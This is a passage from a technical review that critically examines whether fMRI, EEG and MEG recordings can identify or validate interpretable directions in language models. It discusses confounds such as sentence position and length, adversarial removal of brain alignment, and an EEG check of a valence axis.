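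Training with random signals in place of the real recordings also improved on training with answers alone, though by significantly less. So part of the gain came from the extra training objective rather than from the brain data. *MindAlign* (2026) shows a similar effect in a model that describes what people are imagining from fMRI and images. After tuning, the model often did better with random fMRI data than the original image-only model did, and better still with real data. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), by contrast, real fMRI data made a language model slightly less successful at picking the next word from 100 candidates than it was with no brain input.

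However, random numbers are a weak substitute for brain recordings. Brain responses to similar problems resemble one another, but random patterns do not. In the formula above, random patterns give one large target value for the problem being corrected and values near zero for the rest, so the probe learns little that applies to other problems. Shuffling the real recordings among problems would be a better control, because it would preserve the structure of the recordings and break only their link to the problems.

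Xiao and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of 20 people comparing the shapes and textures of images. They gave five models written descriptions of the images. Using the recordings corrected about 80 per cent of the models' wrong answers, more than either baseline did, and again added to the gains from fine-tuning on answers. This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of one dataset. It doesn't clarify the role of the answer key, because the selection steps were largely the same.

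### The missing difference of means

None of the inference-time baselines used a direction learned from labels. The obvious candidate is the difference between the mean representations of problems the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. Another is the difference between the means for problems with true and false conclusions. The individual corrections already use the answer key, so a fair comparison could also use it to choose whether to push the model towards "True" or "False", with the same limits, number of attempts and stopping rule.

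Such baselines were easy to build. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between two group means from human transcripts and tests it at eight layers and eight strengths. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) steers step-by-step reasoning in audio-processing models without retraining them, and cites several earlier studies that steered reasoning in language models.

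Xiao and colleagues came closest to this comparison in their fine-tuning experiments, where they replaced each brain response with a code for the correct label. This substitution turns the push in the formula into a ridge probe for the answer. The label codes worked no better than random signals and sometimes made training on answers worse. They concluded that labels lack the structure needed to guide the model to new problems.

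This result counts against the idea that the fMRI data helped only by revealing which button people pressed, because the labels should then have done at least as well. But the models were already learning from the correct answers, so labels that repeated those answers could add little. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a label direction could steer an unmodified model. A probe may also steer much worse than a difference of means, as it did in Andric's comparison.

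A richer set of text labels would make a better comparison for the recordings. The 70 problems differ in whether the conclusion is negative and whether reaching it takes two premises or three. People probably find some of these combinations harder, so their brain responses may separate them. Researchers could give the regression these two properties as labels, along with the correct answer. If those labels produced the same gain as fMRI, the recordings would have supplied only a description of the problems, which labels can provide at lower cost.

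Another easy alternative is to train on more labelled problems. Xiao and colleagues generated up to 192 extra problems for Mistral-7B, and throughout that range, adding brain guidance still improved on training with answers alone. This suggests the gain is not just a result of having only 70 examples, although a computer can generate thousands of such problems with little effort.

### EEG weights in attention

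A smaller experiment changed which words a model draws on. In an attention step, each token takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, with weights that add up to one. If the weights on three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, doubling the last and rescaling gives about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. Short, Basart and Erisken (2026), in *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, put weights derived from EEG into the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B. These weights gave less influence to alpha rhythms and more to theta and gamma rhythms. The method uses the recordings to weight words, so it doesn't produce a brain-derived direction, which would be a vector in the space of hidden states.

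An earlier study, *Human brain activity for machine attention* (Muttenthaler, Hollenstein and Barrett, 2020), used EEG while training a smaller model to classify relations described in sentences. The EEG data helped more than strong baselines did, but the benefit depended on the task and the frequency band. Short and colleagues used a method that needed no training, and tested the model on reading comprehension with the ZuCo recordings.

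Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Shuffled or misaligned EEG did not produce the same gains, so the match between recordings and words seems to matter. But the gains are tiny. One ZuCo task has 407 sentences, according to *Integrating LLM, EEG, and Eye-Tracking Biomarker Analysis for Word-Level Neural State Classification* (2023). If each sentence had one question, a gain of 0.4 points would be fewer than two extra correct answers, and 1.4 points would be fewer than six.

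Shuffling also breaks the link between the weights and everything else about a word, including its length and frequency. Subramanian and colleagues found that such properties explain very little of one reader's EEG power, but averaging across people can increase the share they explain. If they explain 1 per cent for each of 12 readers and the rest varies independently between readers, they explain about 11 per cent of the average. Short and colleagues found gains particularly with averaged EEG, so weights based on word length and frequency would be a useful comparison.

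The gains were also clearest with EEG from people reading for a specific task. For example, someone looking for a mention of an award will probably respond more to the words that mention it. The EEG may indicate which words matter for the question, which would help the model even if human and model attention worked quite differently.

### Better answers and better explanations

Brain recordings can improve a model by replacing human labels. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki inferred people's preferences from EEG recorded while they read, then used these preferences to train a language model to control the sentiment of its text. The results were comparable to those from training on explicitly stated preferences. This may save annotators effort, but it is not evidence that the model and the readers process sentiment in the same way.

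Xiao and colleagues argue that if moving towards a human brain response repairs a model's error, the model and the brain may share part of their representation of the problem. But under the formula, the correction could also work if the recordings only supply labels that correlate with the answer, or with some other useful property, and the regression finds a matching direction in the model. People could have reached those labels by a completely different process from the model's.

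In the first version, Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy but did not consistently raise or lower their brain alignment by the usual measure. The similarity score that the training targeted did rise on individual problems. Xiao and colleagues point out that people make mistakes too, so a more accurate model need not match people better overall.

An explanation of a model has to account for its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A direction may correct a mistake without addressing its cause. For example, pushing a model towards "False" can compensate for a bias without showing how the model judges a conclusion. Fine-tuning also changes the model that researchers wanted to explain.

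The transitive problems allow a direct test of whether a direction explains the model's reasoning. Suppose a direction represents whether the model treats the premise "Max is slower than Sam" as true. Reversing the value along it should make the model reject the conclusion that Max is slower than Rob, which depends on that premise. The model should still accept that Ned is slower than Max, because that conclusion doesn't depend on the premise.

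## What does it show that a model's activations predict brain activity?

Xiao and colleagues needed a regression linking the model's hidden states to the recordings before they could push the model towards a brain response. Subramanian and colleagues' EEG directions are the weights of a similar regression. Both methods assume that a good fit reflects something about language that the model and the brain share. But a regression uses anything that helps it predict, including a sentence's length or its position in a story, and if the fit depends mainly on such things, the direction does too.

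### The original claim and the noise ceiling

In 2019 Toneva and Wehbe used the hidden states of BERT and similar models to predict brain recordings. They wanted to use language processing in the brain to interpret and improve language processing in machines. Two years later Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the recordings best, and on one set it explained all the variance that any model could. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain, too, understands language by predicting it.

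The 100 per cent is relative to a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do. Brain responses contain random fluctuations that no description of a sentence could predict. To estimate the predictable part, Schrimpf and colleagues used a regression to predict one person's responses from another's. Both people read the same text, so whatever the regression predicts correctly probably comes from the text. The researchers then divided the model's score by this ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate with a voxel's responses at 0.3 and the ceiling is also 0.3, the model scores 100 per cent, although it explains only 9 per cent of the variance in the recording.

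The ceiling includes everything that people's responses have in common, whether or not it concerns language. For example, fMRI signals tend to ramp at the start of a story. One person's ramp predicts another's, so the ramp raises the ceiling, and a model that encoded only elapsed time could score well.

### Testing on neighbouring sentences

Schrimpf and colleagues randomly chose which recordings to test their encoding models on, so a test sentence could come from the middle of a passage whose other sentences were all in the training data. This makes the test too easy, because brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text.

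Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured the effect with a baseline that contains no language. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that is similar to those of nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of other passages. A regression on these lists can predict the brain response to a held-out sentence by copying the responses to its neighbours. On fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, the baseline predicted the responses better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82 per cent of GPT2-XL's fit in one experiment and 63 per cent in another.

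The remedy is to hold back whole passages for testing. The baseline then scores zero, and GPT2-XL scores lower than before. The same five researchers reran the main comparisons this way in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Among models that take context into account, they no longer found a reliable link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity.

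In the passage data, the best layers of GPT2-XL also depended on how the test sentences were chosen. The early and late layers did best with random test sentences, and the middle layers did best with whole passages held back. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the hidden states within a sentence. A researcher who used random test sentences to pick a layer for a brain-derived direction could therefore pick one of the worst layers for predicting brain activity on new passages.

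### Position, word rate and word vectors

GPT2-XL still predicts brain activity when whole passages are held out, so Hadidi and colleagues tested how much of that fit simpler features could explain. They used the position of a word or sentence in the text and the word rate, which is the number of words each recording covers. For the passage data, they also used GloVe, which, like word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector.

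Their measure compares three regressions. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 4 per cent of the variance, the simple features alone explain 5 per cent, and both together explain 5.5 per cent. GPT2-XL then adds only 0.5 points to the simple features, so the simple features account for the other 3.5 of GPT2-XL's 4 points, or 88 per cent of its fit.

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's fit they account for | Where GPT2-XL still added something significant |
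|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | Position, word rate, GloVe | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, 5 people reading sentences | Position, word rate | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | Position, word rate | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

Three other language models gave similar results.

An untrained GPT2-XL, whose weights are random, also predicts brain activity better than chance. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position together accounted for at least 98 per cent of the untrained model's fit in the passage data. This is a simpler explanation than the one some researchers had proposed, that the transformer design is itself brain-like. The model adds a fixed vector for each position to its input, so sentences at the same point in a passage get similar hidden states even without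 training. Its first layer also gives each token's activations a slightly positive average, so when researchers sum them over a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length. Brain-derived directions fitted to this random network would pass a test on held-out recordings but would represent little more than length and position.

In a trained model, a brain-derived direction is likely to be a mixture, because ridge weights are linear in the target, as the formula for Andric's adapter showed. If a voxel's response is the sum of a part that follows position, a part that follows meaning, and noise, then its direction is the sum of a position probe, a meaning probe and a probe fitted to noise. The researcher could first remove simple features such as position from the recordings, but little would remain in these data. Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL explained 3 to 4 per cent of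 the variance in the passage recordings, and that length, position and fixed word vectors accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of that explained variance, which leaves about half of one per cent of the total.

Subramanian and colleagues scrambled the recordings, but this does not rule out the problem, because scrambling also breaks the recordings' link with position. Still, position and the other simple properties they measured probably account for less than half of the fit in their data, since these properties explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in EEG power and the hidden states explained about 3 per cent.

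### How far does the criticism reach?

A word's position isn't always a nuisance variable, because it can track meaning. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data linked this rise to the construction of the sentence's meaning. The amount of meaning built up so far increases with position, so a regression on position captures both, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the two apart. Fixed word vectors such as GloVe aren't a nuisance either, since they contain a good deal about what words mean. The overlap with GloVe suggests that most of the match concerns individual words, which text alone can describe.

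The three datasets are also small and old. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found that only one had chosen its test data at random. Larger studies with longer stories often do find that models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity. AlKhamissi (2025) reports that this link is strong for about the first 2 billion tokens of training and weakens later. If so, much of what a model learns after that point may not affect how well it predicts brain activity, and recordings would be a poor source of directions for explaining that later learning.

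Other work supports the claim that alignment exists more than it supports the usual interpretation of it. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) still found correlations between hidden states and fMRI after reducing the number of dimensions and when using new similarity measures. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found alignment in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, neither surprisal nor the effective number of dimensions of the hidden states matched how alignment varied across layers. The paper concludes that alignment is robust but reveals less than people had assumed about whether models and brains compute in the same way.

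### Removing what predicts the brain

All of this evidence is correlational. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) intervened by training language models to become worse at predicting brain activity, then testing what else they got worse at.

The experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or six people reading stories from a radio programme. Each model had two outputs during training. One predicted words in the story, as usual, and the other used the model's last layer to predict the fMRI response. The brain output was trained to predict as accurately as possible, but a gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of the training signal passed back to the language model, so the model's own weights changed to make the brain output fail. The objective used the squared correlation between predicted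 and actual responses. Without the square, the model could have met the objective by making the predictions negatively correlated with the actual responses, which would leave the brain information intact.

Gradient reversal might damage a model regardless of its target. To check for this, Merlin and Toneva trained control models the same way on the same text, but with the fMRI images in random order. The controls kept their brain alignment, because the shuffled images had no link to the text for the reversed signal to remove.

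The models were then tested on Holmes, a benchmark of more than 200 datasets covering syntax, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. Overall, the control models scored higher than the misaligned ones significantly more often than they scored lower. BERT and Llama showed the effect with both sets of recordings. GPT-2 fell just short of significance with *Harry Potter* (*p* = 0.055) and gave inconsistent results with the radio stories, where the removal worked for only three of the six people. The differences were generally largest for syntax and meaning, but they were not significant for any single area when averaged over all the models and recordings.

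These results leave out some participants, because Merlin and Toneva compared two models only if brain alignment had fallen significantly and word prediction had not changed significantly. For BERT with *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants met this condition. The exclusion is reasonable, since the comparison can't measure the effect of removing alignment if the removal failed. But the excluded models would make a useful check. If they also did worse on Holmes despite keeping their alignment, something other than the loss of alignment must have caused the drop.

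Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports the claim that the information in a model that predicts these recordings overlaps with the information the benchmark tests. This is narrower than their conclusion that brain alignment is important for linguistic competence. Some of the shared information could be as simple as sentence length or part of speech, which are both among the Holmes tasks. Length is also one of the features that explained so much of the fit in the passage data. The shuffled images cannot control for this, because they have no consistent relation to length or to anything else in the text. A stricter control would apply gradient reversal to a text-based target, such as the brain responses predicted from word rate, position and GloVe. If competence fell just as far, the recordings would have added nothing beyond those features.

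Holmes also measures competence by training a classifier on the model's hidden states, so a lower score means that a property has become harder to read out, not necessarily that the model has stopped using it. The models in the comparison predicted words in the stories about as well as the controls did. The training actively preserved this ability, so the models may have learned other ways to predict words, but the result is no evidence that next-word prediction needed the lost information.

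In a companion experiment, brain-tuned models, which were trained to predict the recordings better, outperformed the control models in every setting. This comparison is uneven because the controls had gone through gradient reversal and the brain-tuned models had not. The brain-tuned models also had a significant overall advantage over the original pretrained models in four of six settings. The right control for that gain would be models tuned to predict shuffled recordings.

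### Which features do the work?

Knowing that thousands of numbers jointly predict a voxel says little about which properties matter. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, replaced the hidden states with the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

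*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

For any one token, nearly all the amounts *a* are zero. The network learns the directions *d* by rebuilding hidden states accurately from as few of them as possible. It needs no text labels or brain recordings, so the directions come from neither source. Researchers name each direction, or feature, afterwards by looking at the texts where its amount is largest.

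The model was Google's Gemma-2-2b, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers, and the best-performing autoencoder had about 32,000 features. The recordings came from eight people who heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than the usual 3-tesla kind. Repeating the sentences gave a noise ceiling for each voxel without using anyone else's brain. In most analyses, Lepori and colleagues kept voxels whose signal had a standard deviation at least 0.4 times that of the noise. Averaging three repetitions divides the noise variance by three, so in the weakest of these voxels a perfect model could explain

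0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 1/3) = 0.32

or about a third of the variance.

For each voxel, a first regression selected a small set of features, and a ridge regression then fitted their weights. The selected features, 18 per voxel on average, predicted the voxels' responses about as well as the full hidden states. Many of the features have recognisable meanings. For example, one responds to descriptions of places and scenes, and another to informal talk about feelings and relationships.

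Some voxels could be predicted just as well without any of these features. An earlier study of the same recordings, by Tuckute and colleagues, had identified voxels that respond more strongly to sentences that are hard to process. A sentence's average surprisal predicted the responses of these voxels as well as surprisal and model features did together. The same was true of the middle frontal gyrus, one of the frontal language regions. Average surprisal is a single number computed from the model's output probabilities, so the fit in those voxels is no evidence that the brain shares any particular direction inside the model. Adding the features improved predictions more in regions of the temporal lobe.

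The features that helped predict brain activity were mostly very general. Lepori and colleagues used a type of autoencoder that learns features in nested groups. The first 128 features are trained to roughly reconstruct the model's hidden state on their own, and each later group adds finer detail. Those 128 make up only 0.4 per cent of the features, yet they predicted activity in the brain's language regions better than all the others combined.

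Lepori and colleagues read this as a real correspondence between the main features of the model and those of the brain. They also mention that voxels may be too coarse to show anything finer. One voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so cells tuned to different details may cancel out while a general preference remains. Another possible reason is that each regression had only about 160 sentences to learn from, which makes it much easier to find the useful features among 128 candidates than among 30,000. Under any of these explanations, recordings like these would mostly yield directions for broad properties.

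### How many directions could recordings identify?

A brain scan has thousands of voxels, and an encoding model fits one direction to each. Most of these directions may be redundant. According to Lepori and colleagues, Tuckute and colleagues found that two components capture most of the generalisable variance in the responses. One is processing difficulty, which is associated with rare words and high surprisal. The other is how concrete or abstract the meaning is.

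This limits the directions too, because ridge weights are linear in the target. If all voxels have the same ridge penalty, a voxel whose response mixes difficulty and abstractness has a direction that mixes the directions fitted to each, in the same proportions. Suppose one voxel responds with 3 parts difficulty and 1 part abstractness, a second with 1 part difficulty and 2 parts abstractness, and a third with 2 parts difficulty and −1 part abstractness. The third voxel's direction is the first's minus the second's, so fitting it adds no new information. Apart from noise, all the directions lie in one plane, however many voxels the researcher adds.

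The recordings also don't determine which two directions in the plane are meaningful. Principal component analysis picks axes by how much the data vary along each one, and Tuckute and colleagues needed human ratings of the sentences to interpret the axes. The interpretation therefore still relied on text labels, much as it did when Andric named the axes of the word atlas.

There may be more than two directions. Lepori and colleagues also looked at voxels that responded reliably but followed neither component. Most were hard to predict from the model, but one group responded to sentences about people and relationships. In five of the eight participants, voxels with this profile were concentrated near a region that earlier research had linked to thinking about other people's minds. This group would give a third direction, though a less certain one, because the profile did not appear clearly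 in the other three participants.

The regressions selected 828 different features at least once across the language regions, but this doesn't show that the data identify many more, because different features can stand in for one another. A difficulty score, for instance, could come from a feature for technical vocabulary or from one for the number of tokens in a sentence, and chance may determine which one the regression selects. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the selection on separate halves of the sentences, the features selected most often overall were fairly stable, but those selected for a single voxel were not. For voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, the overlap between the two halves averaged 24 per cent of all the features selected in either. If 18 features are selected in each half, about seven are in common.

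Recording from more regions would not help much either. Features selected for a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in other regions almost as well as they predicted voxels in the same region (0.50 versus 0.51, relative to the noise ceiling).

The number of sentences also limits how many directions the recordings can give. Ridge weights are always weighted sums of the hidden states used for fitting, so even perfect recordings of 200 sentences could give at most 199 independent directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Noise makes the actual number far lower. So far, these recordings seem sufficient to identify two directions with some confidence, and perhaps a few more.

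Finer recordings may distinguish brain regions better. Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, combined a sparse autoencoder with recordings from electrodes inside the skull while people listened to a story. Different brain regions looked much alike when the hidden states were analysed directly, but the sparse features separated them. This doesn't establish how many independent directions such recordings could support, because regions can use different features that still rise and fall together.

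The limit also depends on the sentences. Two components describe the responses to these 200, but other material might bring out other differences, as the logic problems may have done for Xiao and colleagues. For example, the difficulty component includes both word frequency and surprisal, so a direction fitted to it would mix the two. To separate them, researchers would have to play people sentences in which rare words are easy to predict and common words are surprising. They would need text labels for both properties to choose those sentences.

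## Does agreement with the brain make a direction more trustworthy?

Brain recordings might help check directions found in other ways, even if they can identify only a few directions themselves. Suppose researchers build a direction for emotion from labelled stories and find that it also tracks the brain activity of people reading or listening. Andric's complaint about missing external grounding implies that this direction deserves more trust than one that has passed only text-based tests.

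Text labels and language models can share errors that come from text, whereas brain recordings have errors of a different kind, such as sensor noise and head movements. Labels and recordings are therefore unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so a direction that agrees with both is more likely to represent the property its label names.

Andric applies this reasoning to directions, and others have argued the case more broadly. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, in the hope that more human-like representations will help them learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. They take the brain as a model because people are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and because people usually cooperate and explore the world safely.

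However, they propose borrowing neuroscientists' methods for interpretability, such as measuring how a unit responds as a stimulus changes. Their proposal does not use brain recordings as labels.

### What independence buys

Suppose that a new direction is as likely to be right as wrong, where "right" means that it represents the property its label names, and that a text-based test passes 80 per cent of right directions and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong directions, 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones pass, so a direction that passes has an 80 per cent chance of being right.

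Adding a brain-based test with the same error rates raises confidence if its errors are independent of the text test's. It then passes 80 per cent of the 80 right directions and 20 per cent of the 20 wrong ones, which leaves 64 and 4, so confidence rises from 80 per cent to 64 ÷ 68, or 94 per cent. If the brain test makes exactly the same errors as the text test, it passes all 100 directions and confidence stays at 80 per cent.

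| How the errors are related | Right directions passing both | Wrong directions passing both | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Brain test repeats the text result half the time | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Same wrong directions pass, but right ones fail independently | 64% | 20% | 76% |

In the last row, every wrong direction that passed the text test also passes the brain test, while a fifth of the right ones fail it. Passing both tests is therefore slightly weaker evidence that a direction is right than passing the text test alone.

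The brain test also has to separate right directions from wrong ones reasonably well. Mineault and colleagues report that scores for how well vision models predict brain activity have stayed flat for six years on nine datasets. They also cite a study of English speakers listening to podcasts, in which a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses equally well. These comparisons are of whole models, and a single direction may be easier to test. But if the brain test passed 60 per cent of wrong directions instead of 20, confidence in a direction that passed would rise only from 80 to 84 per cent, even if the errors were independent.

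### Where recordings and labels share errors

The people in the scanner respond to the same words the model processes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, used the hidden states of GPT-2 XL to predict MEG recordings of people reading. The earliest peak in accuracy came over the visual areas at the back of the head, 75 to 100 milliseconds after each word appeared. Zhou and colleagues attribute this peak to how the word looks on the screen. Hidden states encode word frequency, frequency correlates with the number of letters, and MEG responds strongly to sudden changes in what people see.

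A "frequency" direction that mostly followed word length could therefore agree with both the labels and the brain. The work on brain alignment found that position and word rate can produce the same kind of false agreement.

Sensor noise and head movements are unrelated to text labels, but they mostly make it harder for a right direction to pass. When a wrong direction passes, the cause is more likely to be something in the words themselves, which also affects the labels. The independent errors are then mostly rejections of right directions, where independence helps least, so the situation is closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

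Text and brains may also share biases that have nothing to do with the stimulus. If people's writing associates nurses with women, people reading it probably make the same association, so a direction that mixes occupation with gender could match both the text and the recordings. Mineault and colleagues worry that AI systems copied from the brain would also copy human prejudices and errors of judgement, so they recommend imitating only selected properties, such as robust perception. Anyone using recordings to check directions would need some other way to decide which human responses count as correct.

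For many properties, the labels already come from people. An annotator who marks a sentence as sad has read it and reacted to it, much as a volunteer in a scanner does. Brain recordings offer a new way to measure how human readers react, but they still rely on human readers.

The best argument for recordings over ratings is that a recording captures responses people do not choose, whereas a rating is a deliberate judgement and may reflect what people think they ought to feel. A recording can also follow a story word by word, without stopping for people to answer. These advantages matter for properties that change quickly or that people cannot easily describe. Labels for word frequency are only counts, so any human data would be new evidence, but researchers could get it more cheaply by timing how long people look at each word.

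### A different system

A brain recording measures a person, so it is evidence about a language model only to the extent that the person and the model represent the property in similar ways. In the same way, a thermometer in one house can help check a thermometer next door only if the two houses are usually about equally warm.

Zhou and colleagues looked for differences between language models and the brain. Their main data were MEG recordings of eight people reading one chapter of a *Harry Potter* book and four reading the next. They ranked the sentences by how badly GPT-2 XL's hidden states predicted the MEG signal, then compared the 100 worst-predicted sentences with 100 well-predicted ones. GPT-3 proposed descriptions of how the two groups differed, and a second model checked those descriptions against other sentences.

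Most of the best-supported descriptions concerned emotion, conflict, or characters using their bodies and surroundings. Zhou and colleagues summarise these under two themes, which are social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. Complex grammar scored as highly as emotional intensity, but they did not follow it up. In recordings of one other person listening to stories, only one of the top ten descriptions was statistically significant, and it concerned fiction or exaggeration. The evidence for the two themes therefore comes mainly from one novel.

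This matters because researchers would particularly like to ground emotion. If the brain signal contains emotional information that the model lacks, a regression will produce a direction from whatever else in the model happens to correlate with the signal.

Zhou and colleagues used the recordings to find where the model was weak, then narrowed the gap by training on labelled text alone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on multiple-choice questions about people's feelings, and separately on questions about everyday physical tasks. Both versions predicted the MEG signal better during most of the first 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and newer models may have much smaller gaps.

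The method can find only what the brain signal contains, so it cannot find features that the model has and people do not, although such features probably exist. For example, a language model has to keep track of how its tokenizer splits words, and a human reader has no tokenizer. A correct direction for the number of tokens in a word might fail a brain test. It might also pass but be mislabeled, because rare words usually have more tokens and take people more effort to read.

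The same difficulty arises with what Mineault and colleagues call "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make. For example, an image classifier might call a cow on sand a camel because it gives too much weight to the background, which people give little weight. This is a reason to use human data when training a better classifier. But an explanation of the mistake has to include the background, and a search guided by brain responses could miss it.

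A model may also use a human-like feature in an unfamiliar way. A person reading about a frightened character may become tense, while the model might use its representation of fear to choose the character's next line or to guess whether a review of the book will be favourable. Agreement with the brain would not distinguish between these uses, but changing the value along the direction and observing the output could.

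Defenders of grounding can answer that language models learn from what people write, so they are likely to acquire many of the distinctions people make. Agreement with a brain would then be some evidence about the model, though weak. They can also argue that interventions don't settle what a direction represents. The desperation vector, for example, might represent urgency, and a brain response specific to either desperation or urgency would help to decide. But finding such a response requires texts sorted by whether they express desperation or urgency, and researchers could test the direction on those texts directly.

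### A valence direction checked against EEG

The most detailed attempt to check a text-derived direction against the brain concerns valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the direction from nine very short stories, one for each emotion category in a public EEG dataset. The amusement story, for example, is about a puppy that sneezes so hard it falls over backwards.

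A language model wrote 50 paraphrases of each story. Radwan and colleagues ran the paraphrases through Qwen3-4B, took the hidden state of the last token at the second-to-last layer, and averaged the states for each emotion. They then applied principal component analysis to the nine averages, kept the component with the most variance, and set its sign so that joy was positive.

The axis separates positive from negative film reviews fairly well, scoring a random positive review above a random negative one about 83 per cent of the time. Radwan and colleagues say this matches a probe trained on 5,000 labelled examples, but they report two scores for such a probe, 0.837 and 0.951, and the axis comes close only to the lower one.

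In the EEG dataset, 123 people watched 28 emotional video clips of about 30 seconds each. Radwan and colleagues measured the power in five frequency bands at 32 electrodes and averaged over viewers and time, which gave 160 numbers per clip. They also ran a written description of each clip through the language model to find its position on the valence axis. They then used ridge regression to predict that position from the EEG, testing on one held-out clip at a time. Predicted and actual positions correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.07 for a random direction and 0.87 for a version of the axis from the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

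These correlations are strong, and the axis was built without EEG. But there are only three or four clips for each emotion. When one angry clip is held out, the regression is still trained on the other angry clips, so identifying the clip's emotion may be enough to predict well. Holding out every clip of an emotion at once would be a stricter test.

The agreement may also rest on a few clips. The correlation across all 28 clips was 0.48 at the best combination of electrode and frequency band. It was 0.87 for the nine clips showing anger, amusement or tenderness, and −0.02 for the other 19. Those 19 include clips showing joy, sadness, fear and disgust, and a general valence signal should separate joy from the other three. This breakdown suggests a contrast between anger and warm feelings more than a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, though the full regression combines 160 measurements and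 may draw on more of the clips.

That electrode sits towards the back of the head, and the signal was strongest over visual areas. Radwan and colleagues attribute the signal to visual processing of highly arousing clips, and do not claim to have found where the brain represents valence. An angry scene looks different from a tender one, and a written description of it contains different words. The EEG and the language model could therefore agree because both reflect differences between the scenes, without sharing a representation of pleasantness. The pattern was also absent in individual viewers, whose average correlation was −0.06 at the eight electrodes that worked best for the group.

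### Did the EEG add anything to the ratings?

The same 123 people had also rated how pleasant the clips were. Their average ratings correlated with the valence axis at 0.944, well above the 0.80 for EEG. The EEG predicted the ratings themselves at 0.86.

These three numbers allow a rough test of whether the recordings added anything to the ratings. If the axis and the EEG shared only what the ratings capture, they should correlate at about 0.944 × 0.86 = 0.81, and they actually correlated at 0.80. Twenty-eight clips are too few to rule out a small extra contribution from the EEG, but there is no sign of one. The EEG therefore gives little reason to trust the axis more than the ratings already justify.

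Ratings can also reveal a bad direction without a brain recording. Radwan and colleagues used the same method to build an axis for arousal, which is how exciting or calming something is. The valence axis correlated at 0.70 with people's valence ratings of single words, but the arousal axis reached at most 0.18 with arousal ratings. The ratings also showed that the method does not work in every model. The correlation with the clip ratings was above 0.9 for all six sizes of Qwen3 but only 0.13 for TinyLlama, the model in Andric's main experiment.

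Neither ratings nor EEG can show that a model uses the axis. Radwan and colleagues removed it from Qwen3-4B's hidden states and trained a new sentiment probe on what was left. The probe's score fell from 0.909 to 0.907, a larger drop than from removing random directions, but nearly all the information about sentiment was still available. They did not steer the model with the axis, and they describe their results as evidence that the direction exists. Anthropic's researchers tested emotion vectors by intervening in Claude. Those vectors have no brain data behind them, but the tests are better evidence of what affects a model's behaviour.

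In a second study, *LLM-derived emotion vectors predict MEG responses beyond acoustics and word embeddings*, Ma and Li (2026) try to separate emotion from simpler features. They had Qwen3-8B write Chinese stories about 100 topics in each of 12 emotions, and averaged the hidden states to get one vector per emotion. They then scored every word of a Mandarin audiobook of *The Little Prince* by its similarity to each vector. The scores predicted MEG responses in the upper part of both temporal lobes in 32 listeners.

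Ma and Li also removed from the MEG signal whatever pitch, loudness and Qwen's word embeddings could predict, and found that listeners' remaining responses still resembled one another. It is unclear from their conference abstract whether the emotion scores predicted this remaining signal or the original one. If it was the original, the narrator's voice could explain the result, since a good narrator makes a sad passage sound sad. The choice of embeddings also matters. A similarity score is close to a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so removing everything that the same layer's hidden states can predict would leave the scores almost nothing to explain.

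### Emotion classifiers trained on EEG

Radwan and colleagues also report that networks trained on EEG develop the valence axis without being given it. They examined 36 classifiers trained to recognise the nine emotions from EEG. The more accurate a classifier was, the more closely the main axis of its internal features matched the language model's (*r* = 0.885).

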